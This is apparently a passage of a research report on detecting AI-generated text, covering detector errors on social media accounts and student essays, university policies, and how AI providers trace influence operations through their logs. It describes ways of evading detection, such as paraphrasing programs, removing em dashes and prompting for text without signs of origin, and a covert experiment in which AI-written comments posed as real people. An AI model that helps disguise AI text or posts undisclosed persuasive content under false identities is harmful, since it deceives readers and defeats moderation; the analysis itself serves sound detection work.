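A high false positive rate is also a problem when the sample is small. RADAR flagged 40.00% of the Republican subreddit's comments in 2019 and 40.07% in 2024, each with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If RADAR detects 90% of AI-generated comments, they could make up anywhere from zero to about 12% of the 2024 comments.

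*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* addresses some of these difficulties in a study of 5.1 million web pages. Its model estimates false positive rates separately by detector, language, type of website, text length and how well connected the site is, using pages from before 2022 as human examples. Detection rates come from labelled benchmarks and vary by detector and language. The study estimates that 22.9% to 24.4% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, a range that accounts for the uncertainty in all these rates. The same method could work for social media if platforms gave researchers enough old posts.

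*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares how detector scores changed in different groups of posts between 2021–22 and 2024–25. This can show whether AI text increased faster in one group than in another, but the study does not estimate the total share of AI text. The detector separated AI posts from human ones well, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the model. On comments, the AUROCs were only 0.55 to 0.66 for three of the four models, so the study could use only some of its AI examples to interpret the comment scores.

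### Judging an account instead of a post

A moderator often has many posts from the same account and can count how many of them a detector flags. If each post has a probability p of a flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least k flags among n posts is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i posts from n.

Suppose a detector catches 30% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 5% of posts are AI-written, only 44% of its flags on single posts are correct. The table shows the results when a moderator applies the same detector to 20 posts from each account.

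| Flags required out of 20 | AI accounts caught | Human accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 33.2% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 89.3% | 0.06% |

If 5% of accounts are run by AI and the moderator requires three flags, about 88% of the accounts the moderator flags are run by AI. The detector is no better at judging individual posts than before.

This calculation holds only if errors are independent, meaning that a wrong flag on one post doesn't make a wrong flag on the next more likely. That is unrealistic for one person's posts, because someone who writes carefully punctuated paragraphs, or uses a limited set of phrases in a second language, does so in post after post. If the detector mistakes that style for AI prose once, it will probably do so again.

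Suppose the 2% false positive rate is an average, and the detector flags 21% of the posts of one person in twenty but only 1% of everyone else's. Then 82% of the smaller group would have three or more of 20 posts flagged. So would 4.2% of all human accounts, compared with 0.7% if everyone had the same 2% rate. Nearly all the wrongly flagged accounts would belong to the smaller group. If 5% of accounts were run by AI, only about 55% of the flagged accounts would be AI accounts.

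Collecting more posts would not help these writers. If the moderator looked at 40 posts and required six flags, the share of the smaller group wrongly flagged would rise from 82% to 87%.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, but these averages don't show whether the flags were spread evenly or fell repeatedly on a few people.

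Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over each user's messages. On Fox8-23, a collection of tweets from real bots, one of their classifiers had an AUROC of 0.72 on single messages and about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, 20 messages should have given more than 0.99. By that measure, the 20 messages provided about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

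Pooling each user's messages helped Binoculars much less on the researchers' own collection. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 on single messages to 0.75 on accounts, although users had at least eight test messages each on average. Pooling eight independent messages should have raised it to about 0.89. One likely reason is that the users wrote in 17 languages. If Binoculars gives higher scores in some languages than in others, averaging one user's messages doesn't remove the difference.

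The Fox8-23 result probably overstates how well pooling would work now. The researchers who built Fox8-23 found the bots through messages that revealed them as bots, and the tweets predate current models. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their classifiers may do much worse on more advanced bots, and oppose automatically banning accounts based on a score.

Misses can cluster by account too. A 30% detection rate might mean that the detector catches 60% of posts from accounts that use an ordinary chatbot and none from accounts that use a fine-tuned model. If the AI accounts are split evenly between the two kinds, requiring at least three flags in 20 posts catches about half of the accounts, instead of the 96.5% expected if every post independently had a 30% chance of being flagged.

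Many accounts also mix human and AI posts. If a person uses AI for a quarter of their posts, the detector in the example flags 9% of all their posts, and the account has about a 27% chance of reaching three flags. Whether a moderator should try to catch such an account depends on the platform's rules.

Studies of real platforms suggest that some accounts use AI much more than others. La Cava and colleagues found that a small fraction of users often posted much of a subreddit's AI text. Sun and colleagues examined 1,000 Medium authors who had published at least ten articles, including at least one flagged by the study's classifier. Among those with 1,000 followers or fewer, the classifier flagged 54% of articles on average, and authors with more followers tended to have lower rates. A false positive rate below 2% can't plausibly explain an average of 54%, even if errors are concentrated in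 some authors.

A low rate of flagged posts is harder to interpret. If a detector flags four of a person's 20 recent posts, the moderator can also run it on the person's posts from before ChatGPT. If it flags four of 20 old posts, it is probably reacting to the person's style. If it flags none of 100 old posts, the recent ones become much more suspicious. Accounts created since late 2022 have no such posts to compare.

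## Student writing

A teacher has several advantages over a social media moderator. A 1,500-word essay has about 2,000 tokens, ten times the length at which the European Code starts to require a watermark. The teacher often has earlier work by the same student and can ask the student to explain the new essay. A class usually answers the same question, so the teacher can compare an essay with other students' answers and with a chatbot's.

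Errors do more harm in student writing, because a flag can lead to an accusation against a named person. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who writes 30 essays during a degree has a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 0.3%. But errors tend to depend on a person's style, so some students would be wrongly flagged far more often than others. Early detectors often wrongly flagged people writing in a second language.

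### Non-native writers and false accusations

In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven early detectors on essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged over 60% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with under 10% of essays by native speakers, according to the summary in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026). English learners tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, so detectors based on predictability misclassified their writing as AI-generated.

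Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt (2026) tested four detectors on 160 long papers, 40 of them written entirely by humans. Those 40 were written before 2019 by graduate students who were not native English speakers. The online training module *A flag is not a verdict* reports that three of the four detectors flagged none of them. With only 40 papers, the 3/n rule means that these three detectors could still have a false positive rate of up to 7.5%, which is far below the 60% found in 2023.

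The detectors missed AI text much more often than they wrongly flagged human text. When the researchers used a prompt to make AI passages sound more like student writing, one detector caught 22.5% of the papers and another caught 2.5%. These papers mixed human and AI sections, which makes them hard to classify even without rewording, so rewording may explain only part of the low rates.

A student's risk of being wrongly flagged depends on which detector the university uses. *Style as a Confound* tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none of them, but MAGE (a trained classifier) flagged 17%, Fast-DetectGPT (a zero-shot detector) 25%, RADAR 88% and log-likelihood 99.8%. A detector that flags nearly every manuscript would probably flag native speakers' writing too, so the highest rates seem to come more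 from badly chosen thresholds than from bias against non-native writers.

The manuscripts also had versions edited by native speakers. If non-native wording caused the flags, editing should have reduced them. After editing, the flag rate fell from 17% to 8% for MAGE but rose from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT. Some detectors may therefore be more likely to flag learners' English, and others polished academic English.

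University panels have sometimes ignored these differences. *Catching the wrong students*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes a case before the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales. The university had never considered whether Turnitin, a plagiarism checker with an AI detector, might be less reliable for non-native speakers, and the ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint. In July 2025 the ombudsman published summaries of four cases about AI-assisted misconduct. Three involved international or second-language students, and it fully or partly upheld three of the four complaints. These four cases can't show how common wrong accusations are.

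### What markers notice

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to five online psychology exams, using accounts for 33 invented students. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) report in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* that markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%), and only two of those flags mentioned AI. This was an easy test for the markers because the researchers had not edited GPT-4's wording.

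The AI answers received grades just over half a classification boundary, or about five percentage points, above those of real students. They did worse only in a final-year module, but that module had just three AI essays.

Markers flagged four of 46 papers with short answers of up to 200 words and none of 17 essays of about 1,500 words. This doesn't show that short answers are easier to identify, because markers who caught 8.7% of each kind would still miss all 17 essays about one time in five.

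The university had told markers to look for answers that seemed too good for a timed exam, for material the course had not covered, and for references that did not support the claims. Teachers can use these clues because they know the course, unlike a general classifier. Some markers also put the exam questions into ChatGPT and compared its answers with the suspicious ones. But marking was anonymous, so they could not compare an answer with the student's earlier work.

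A watermark would have done much better on the same submissions. OpenAI's detector catches most psychology passages of 200 words, the length of one answer, and a detector could score the four answers in each short-answer paper together. But GPT-4 had no watermark in 2023, and OpenAI still watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, so a student in Reading could get answers without a watermark today.

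German lecturers caught a larger share of AI text than the Reading markers did, but they knew that some of what they were reading was AI-generated. In the 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke, which Ramos reviews, they caught 57% of the AI excerpts but wrongly suspected 36% of the human ones. If one thesis in ten were AI-written and lecturers judged theses as accurately as the excerpts, only about 15% of the theses they suspected would be AI-written. The AI detectors in the study also did only slightly better than chance.

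Instructions may help some teachers identify AI-generated text. In *DEDICAITE*, a randomised test, two groups of university teachers, only one of which received instructions, identified 66% and 63.8% of texts correctly, a difference that chance could explain. Among teachers outside the humanities, however, those who received instructions were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for those who did not. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) warns that asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay produces many false positives and false negatives.

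### Drafts that an AI has edited

Many students write their own sentences from a chatbot's outline, or write a draft and ask an AI to correct, translate or restructure it. The words and the ideas can then come from different sources. Watermark detectors and classifiers test only the words, so neither can measure how much help the student had.

The table shows what each method can detect. "Probably" marks an inference from how the method works.

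| What the AI did | Watermark, if the model has one | Classifier | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the argument and outline | No mark | Probably no flag | May notice ideas from outside the course |
| Corrected grammar only | Usually too weak to detect | Depends on the detector and the number of changes | Probably notices little |
| Rewrote the student's draft | Mark throughout | Often a flag | May notice a change from earlier work |
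| Translated the student's draft | Mark throughout | Probably often a flag | May notice a change from earlier work |
| Wrote the whole essay | Mark throughout | Usually a flag | Often notices nothing |

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (August 2026) reported a warning that Claude's watermark might appear on human writing that Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that grammar corrections may be too few to register, but both can be true because models differ in how much they change when asked for light editing.

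*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examined AI polishing of reviews of scientific papers, where the rules often allow AI to improve the language but not to supply the content. Models added new content to the "polished" reviews when the prompt included the paper under review, allowed a generous length and did not tell the model to preserve the content. The detector Pangram was more likely to flag these reviews. A student who pastes in the assignment question with a draft and asks for improvements could likewise get new arguments without asking for them.

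*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of commercial detectors on edited text. It used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract to improve the prose, and separately wrote a new abstract from the article. The table shows the share of abstracts that Pangram and GPTZero flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

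| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI rewrote the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

How good the results in the middle row are depends on whether a university allows AI editing. Pangram missed between a fifth and a third of the violations if editing is banned, and wrongly flagged most of the people who followed the rules if it is allowed. Karr and colleagues call this editing "light", but their prompt asked the model to rewrite the prose and make at least some changes. We can therefore infer little from these figures about a student who only accepts spelling corrections.

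Karr and colleagues then put the texts through Undetectable AI, a program that rewords text to avoid detection. Afterwards, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-written or AI-edited versions. The researchers conclude that an honest student who uses AI to edit a draft runs a higher risk of punishment than a dishonest one who disguises an AI essay. But the program made the texts longer and less varied in vocabulary, and the researchers did not check whether it changed their meaning, so a disguised essay might lose marks even if no detector flagged it.

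In the test on peer reviews, rewording helped fully AI-written reviews avoid detection by Pangram and GPTZero, but made both detectors more likely to flag human-written reviews that an AI had polished.

Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent published abstracts in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry. Theology's usual style can't be the whole reason, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Some recent authors probably used AI, but human writing may also have changed. Thomas Winters, who teaches AI at KU Leuven, says in the Dutch-language article *AI-detectie is niet waterdicht, toch bloeit de sector* that people now use more of the phrases associated with chatbots. The article adds that Pangram's human training examples all date from before ChatGPT, so a detector could mistake a new human habit for AI.

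Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem of permitted editing. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, tested this on essays with eight levels of AI involvement. They ranged from 916 essays that students wrote before ChatGPT to essays that an AI wrote from the question alone, some of which another program then reworded. In between were essays that an AI corrected, rewrote or composed from a summary of the student's points.

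They then treated different levels of AI involvement as acceptable and measured how well four research detectors separated acceptable essays from forbidden ones. When only fully human essays were acceptable, the detectors' AUROCs were 0.87 to 0.94. When AI-corrected and AI-rewritten drafts were also acceptable, the share of forbidden essays that the detectors caught at a 5% false positive rate often fell close to zero. A rewritten student draft can score as high as an essay the AI wrote alone, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging rewritten drafts will also miss most fully AI-written essays.

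Yang and colleagues found that detectors had similar weaknesses in Chinese. The detectors' average AUROC was 12% lower on texts that humans and AI had produced together in various ways than on ordinary AI continuations of a human opening. The table shows the AUROCs of three detectors.

| Text | SpecDetect | Binoculars | BLOOMZ-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI continued a short human opening | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
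| AI wrote the last 50% to 75% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AI wrote the last 15% to 35% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| AI lightly rewrote a human text | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| AI thoroughly rewrote a human text | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Detector scores tend to rise with the share of AI-written sentences, but they barely distinguish a light rewrite from a thorough one. BLOOMZ-3B did slightly worse on the thorough rewrites. A low score therefore doesn't mean the AI changed little.

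Some newer methods are designed to estimate how much an AI has edited a text. *MixDetect* (2026) predicts both how much of a text an AI changed and how heavily. Its overall estimate went up after AI editing in 99.5% of pairs of original and edited texts. The correlation between its estimates and the number of words changed was about 0.72, where 1 would mean that it ranked every text in the right order. That could help a researcher compare groups of essays, but it would often misjudge which of two students had more help. Even a perfect estimate of the number of words changed would make a translation look like the heaviest use of AI.

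AI editing leaves less consistent traces than AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI-edited text uses "notably" 27 times as often as human text and "consequently" 21 times as often. Many students learn to use such words in academic essays, so their presence is weak evidence that a particular student used AI.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, says AI drafts that people have revised are the hardest cases for the company, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific text, flagged no human-written peer reviews and caught nearly all the AI-written ones, but it often labelled human reviews as AI after an AI had polished them. A detector that rarely flags unedited human writing can therefore still be unsuitable for enforcing a rule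 that allows AI editing.

### Short answers, lab reports and problem sets

Some student work leaves little choice of wording. If the right answer is "mitochondria", every student who knows it writes the same word as the chatbot. Hao considers it meaningless to ask whether an AI generated a single word or a brief phrase. Pangram needs at least 50 words, so it can assess the Reading exam's 160-to-200-word answers but not a two-sentence answer.

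Solutions to mathematics and programming problem sets are also hard to watermark because their content can vary so little. The explanations between steps can vary more, so a teacher who asks students to justify each step gets more text to test. The justifications also make it easier to notice a method that the course never taught.

Students in a class follow the same lab procedure, so the methods sections of their lab reports will resemble one another whether or not an AI helped. No study here tested lab reports, but results for chemistry abstracts give some indication of how detectors might perform on them. In Karr and colleagues' recent sample, Pangram flagged 74% of the AI-rewritten chemistry abstracts and 92% of the theology ones, while GPTZero flagged 46% of the chemistry abstracts and 58% of the theology ones. Text with many numbers and symbols tended to score lower. Detectors might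 therefore flag fewer science students and miss more AI use among them.

Layout can push a score the other way, toward AI. After the programmer Eric S. Raymond disputed Pangram's verdict on a post, Spero said that the post's bullet points might have led the detector to overestimate the share of AI text. Lab reports often contain lists of materials and results, so a teacher could reduce this problem by testing only the discussion section, if it is long enough.

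For fixed questions, Hao and a colleague developed GPTCollider, which compares each student's essay with a large collection of AI essays on the same question, for example 200. Long stretches in common suggest that the student copied from an AI, even if the student edited the rest, so this is one of the few methods that can work on text that is part human and part AI. It is practical only with a small number of known questions, and a reworded passage may no longer match. On highly constrained questions, essays by students who worked alone will also match the AI essays, so a teacher would need human answers from before ChatGPT to see how much overlap is normal.

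### University rules in 2026

Universities disagree about how to use AI detector scores. Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that many institutions treat scores as evidence in misconduct cases, and some set a threshold above which disciplinary action may follow. They also describe a market that sells score checks to anxious students.

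A threshold based on the percentage of AI text works only if detectors measure that percentage well. Lucky Atamhenwan tested Turnitin on 81 essays with different amounts of AI writing and found that detectors may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use (Times Higher Education, *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026). A fixed threshold could then catch a student who used a little AI and miss one who used a lot. Scarfe and colleagues note that Turnitin found more false positives when its detector put the AI share of a document below 20%.

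Other universities have turned detectors off. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, according to Kapadia, writing for the editing company Enago. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, and at the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin claimed, about 750 of them would have been wrongly flagged. Pittsburgh, Michigan State, Northwestern and Texas made similar decisions. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, only about eight of Vanderbilt's papers would have been wrongly flagged, so this argument against detectors is weaker for the best current tools. Lowering the false positive rate does not solve the difficulty with permitted editing.

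The University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that a detector's effectiveness can change within a semester, because companies keep releasing and updating models. A university that bases its policy on a published test would therefore need to repeat the test regularly on its own students' old essays.

Watermarks don't settle a misconduct case either. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out that careful work that Claude helped to phrase can carry a watermark, while an essay to which the student added only a few synonyms can go undetected. A teacher who finds a watermark can reasonably ask how the student used AI, but would need other evidence to decide whether that use broke the rules.

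### Drafts, keystrokes and oral checks

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, the student's disclosure of AI use and the student's own explanation of the work. Word processors can save drafts and version histories automatically, and these can help an innocent student show that an essay developed over several days. They are weaker evidence of guilt, because a thousand words that appear at once may come from a chatbot or from another program where the student wrote them. A student can also create a plausible history by asking an AI for a rough draft and then for improvements.

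Keystroke records are harder to fake. Hao, who works at ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test, explains that people composing a text pause, type in bursts, go back and revise. The records show almost none of this when someone pastes in an essay, and a different pattern when someone copies one out by hand. Hao cites studies from 2025 in which such records distinguished genuine writing from copying. The errors in keystroke analysis should also differ from a text classifier's, since a student whose prose resembles a chatbot's may still type like someone composing.

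These records work best in supervised, computer-based tests, where the software logs everything. A student who writes an essay at home on several devices, or dictates it, leaves an incomplete record. Typing patterns may also vary with disability or second-language use, so a detector that relies on them needs separate tests for false positives.

Keystroke logs also raise privacy concerns because they can identify people as well as show how they wrote. Researchers have used keystroke patterns to recognise repeat test-takers. A university that collects the logs has to decide who can see them and how long to keep them. Karr and colleagues similarly warn that teachers need to check privacy laws, such as FERPA in the United States and GDPR in the European Union, before uploading students' work to a detector run by an outside company.

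An oral check, which tests whether students can explain their work, takes much more staff time than running a detector. Ten-minute interviews with all 295 students in the largest Reading module would take about 49 hours, while interviewing one student in ten would take about five. Choosing those students at random avoids singling out people with a particular writing style, but would miss most of those who cheated. Choosing students by detector score would catch more of the cheating, but the detector's biases would affect who is interviewed.

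None of the studies above measured how often oral checks reach the wrong conclusion. A student who has studied an AI essay carefully might explain it well, while a student who is nervous or speaking a second language might struggle to explain their own essay. Oral checks also differ from detectors because they assess understanding, which is what the essay was meant to measure in many courses.

Supervised exams avoid most of the problem. Scarfe and colleagues call them the simple solution, and some universities have returned to them since the pandemic. But online exams at home are cheaper to run and suit some students better, including those with mental health conditions or outside responsibilities. Supervised exams also can't replace coursework that takes weeks. Scarfe and colleagues expect that universities will have to accept AI in such work and design assignments that include it.

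## Influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them. A teacher usually knows which student handed in an essay, but a moderator who sees a suspicious political post may know nothing about the person behind it, and the account name may be false. An investigator therefore needs to know whether an AI model wrote the text, which model it was, and who was behind the text.

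Classifiers and experienced readers can judge only whether AI wrote a text. A watermark can show that a particular provider's model processed it, although Anthropic warns that very short passages may give no reliable signal. None of these methods identifies the person responsible. If a Chinese dissident in Berlin uses Claude to translate a post about police violence, the translation carries Claude's watermark, but insults that a police employee generates in reply with an open-weight model may carry none.

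### Slips in published text

AI use is easiest to identify when operators forget to delete the model's remarks from the text. In December 2023, BBC journalists and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DCWeekly.org, a supposed Washington news site, as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Some of its articles still contained model-generated notes about the political tone requested in the prompt. The notes showed that AI had rewritten the articles, but not who ran the site. Clemson's researchers linked it to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer living in Moscow, partly because it had shared a server with his other websites.

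Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, then compared nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after its operators began using AI tools. The site's output roughly doubled and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators could have hired more writers, so the increase alone would be weak evidence of AI use, and a study of one site can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

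Chatbot refusals posted by mistake have also exposed social media accounts. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals. Many of the tweets were from people quoting ChatGPT, but the search also led to 1,140 accounts that promoted the same few websites, mainly about cryptocurrency. These are the bots in the Fox8-23 collection. In 2024 OpenAI reported that some influence operators had published its models' refusals on social media and on their own websites.

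A leftover chatbot phrase is strong evidence that the text containing it is AI-generated, because a human writer is unlikely to add one by accident. It provides little evidence of how much other AI text a campaign has published, since an operator can find and delete such phrases with a simple search.

A covert experiment on Reddit shows that readers may notice little when operators are careful. Over about four months ending in early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from past posts. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. Forum members awarded the accounts more than 100 "deltas",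 which mark a changed view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' draft paper, reports that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments. The moderators, whose rules forbid undisclosed AI text, learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards.

The experiment did not test whether anyone could have identified the comments as AI-generated. Arguments on this forum often run to several paragraphs, long enough for a commercial classifier. The readers had no particular reason to be suspicious, and in the conversation study in Ramos's review, a warning made people much better at recognising an AI partner.

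### What providers find in their own records

A provider log is the record an AI company keeps of what people asked its models and what the models wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company used its log to investigate an operation it nicknamed Fish Food. The ChatGPT accounts involved had links to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar.

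The table compares Fish Food with four other operations. One is from the same report, one from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), one from the August report on Russia, and one from OpenAI's October report, which Antoniuk (2026) summarises in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

| Operation | What ChatGPT wrote | What came from elsewhere | What pointed to the operators |
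|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | Batches of comments, translated posts | Some of the same accounts' other posts | Russian prompts, business plans for Rybar |
| "Cyber special operations" | Edited status reports | Posts and memes attacking a Japanese politician | Accounts of police campaigns in the status reports |
| Tech and Tariffs | Short comments, cartoons | Posts falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked data | Chinese prompts, police terminology |
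| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts, replies | Website articles, mostly copied | Russian prompts, requests to hide signs of Russian authorship |
| Social Research Center | Fake leaked documents, audio scripts | Research by local employees | Mostly Russian prompts, a fabricated identity |

All of these operations also published material that ChatGPT did not write. The clearest example is the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI examined 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A classifier that correctly labelled these articles human would not have detected the fraud.

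Prompts reveal more about operators than the published text does, because operators tell the model what they want. The Burke Institute's promoters asked in Russian for English posts without linguistic clues to their origin. But a single request can be innocent, since someone who asks for ten short comments about electricity prices might be a marketing student. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore bases its decisions on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model.

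Even with access to the prompts, investigators often can't tell who is behind an operation. OpenAI could not determine how the Fish Food comments reached the accounts that posted them, so some of those accounts might belong to paid intermediaries or sympathisers. In the Tech and Tariffs case, it could not establish which institution the operators worked for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that used Claude to run over a hundred social media bot accounts for several clients. The clients' messages resembled state propaganda, but Anthropic did not confirm that a state had paid for them.

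Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes newer cases and covers December 2025 to August 2026. WDBO, an American radio station, reports that it includes nine influence cases, originating in places from Russia, Iran and Turkey to South Asia and Africa. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to push one political view over a week. Anthropic points out that an AI provider may see operators building a campaign, while a social media company can spot it only once its posts are circulating.

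These reports cannot show how common AI-assisted influence operations are. Anthropic says it selects its most notable and novel cases. For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat analysts looked at how groups they already tracked used Gemini. Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use by influence operators, but that figure excludes any groups Google didn't know about.

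### Matching a post with a log

Srinivasan describes retrieval-based detection as storing everything a model writes in a database that people can search. The simplest search looks for the same sequence of words. This suits short text better than a watermark does, because every word counts as evidence, while a watermark detector can use only the word choices that the key influenced. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's watermark detector would catch about 29% of watermarked 62-token posts. An exact copy of a post that long would be easy to find in the database, and a match would rarely be a coincidence.

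How rarely depends on the size of the log and the variety of the wording. Suppose that a log holds N comments on the same news story, and that a person who has never used the model writes another. If the wording of such a comment has B bits of entropy and all wordings are equally likely, the expected number of accidental matches is

N × 2^(−B)

With a million stored comments and an average of 1 bit per token, a 62-token post would have about a one in 4.6 trillion chance of matching one of them by accident. The chance would rise to about one in a hundred for a post of 27 tokens, or 20 words. An eight-token comment like "Great post, thank you for sharing!" would match about 3,900 of the million. Real comments match more often than this because people and models both use some wordings more often than others.

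Several matches from one prompt are much stronger evidence than a single match. If each of the six Fish Food tweets had a one in 1,000 chance of an accidental match, and the matches were independent, all six would match by chance only once in 10^18 cases. Investigators also have to check which text came first. If someone asks ChatGPT to check the spelling of an existing post, the log will contain a nearly identical post that ChatGPT didn't write. The prompt and the time of the request can usually show whether this happened.

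Operators can defeat a search for exact words by rewording the text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues tested a search that matches meaning instead. They built a paraphrasing program that cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, an early zero-shot detector, from about 70% to under 5% at a 1% false positive rate. Their search compared each suspect text with a database of 15 million model outputs and flagged it if the closest match in meaning was similar enough. It caught 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts at the same false positive rate.

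Their passages were about 300 tokens long, so the result may not carry over to tweets. A growing log also needs a stricter standard of similarity. If a human text has a probability q of seeming to match any one stored output, its chance of matching at least one of N outputs is

1 − (1 − q)^N

To keep this at 1%, q has to be below about one in 1.5 billion with 15 million outputs, and below one in 100 billion with a billion outputs. That may be possible for a long article on an unusual subject, but it is much harder for a short complaint that data centres are pushing up electricity bills, the message of one Chinese campaign in OpenAI's June report. Many Americans hold that opinion and express it in similar words, so a search by meaning would match their posts as well.

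### Privacy and trust in the company

A complete log would hold users' medical questions, legal drafts and private letters. If anyone could search it, a manager could paste in an employee's letter of complaint and learn whether ChatGPT had written it. A company could instead store numerical fingerprints of word sequences, which would expose less in a data breach. But fingerprints of exact wording stop matching after an edit, and someone who stole them could still test guesses about short texts. Deleting old records also protects users, though a post could then match only recent outputs. These drawbacks may help explain why the European Code leaves logging optional.

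Outsiders can inspect the public posts in a company's report but not the log, so they have to trust the company's claim that the two match. They can sometimes confirm other parts of a case. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers listed by the Burke Institute say the institute falsely claimed them as affiliates. This supports OpenAI's description of the institute, but not the company's claim that people in Russia wrote the promotional posts with ChatGPT.

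Independent confirmation matters most where a company has a stake in the subject. OpenAI's June report concerns campaigns against data centres, which its business depends on, and against OpenAI itself. The company found no evidence that either campaign had spread much beyond the accounts running it. X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the same post independently of OpenAI's assessment, which supports one part of OpenAI's case.

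### Open-weight models and edited text

A company's logs cover only what people do with its own models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI, the user described in the reports hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines.

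OpenAI's investigators found posts and memes that matched the description, but none appeared to come from its models. They made the connection through a hashtag listed in the status report. The hashtag had begun to appear on X, Pixiv and Blogspot in late October. Searching the log for the posts would have found nothing. If the user had also polished the reports with a local model, OpenAI would have had no reason to investigate.

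Operators who use a commercial model sometimes edit its text to hide its origin. In two reported cases, they removed the em dashes that many readers associate with ChatGPT, which garbled one article on a Ghanaian news site. Such edits may fool a reader, but they would do little to defeat a watermark or a log of the model's output. If an operator deletes five dashes from a 400-token article, and each token's watermark score depends on the two tokens before it, about 96% of the watermark's evidence survives. A full rewrite would destroy the watermark, but searching the log for text with a similar meaning might still find the original.

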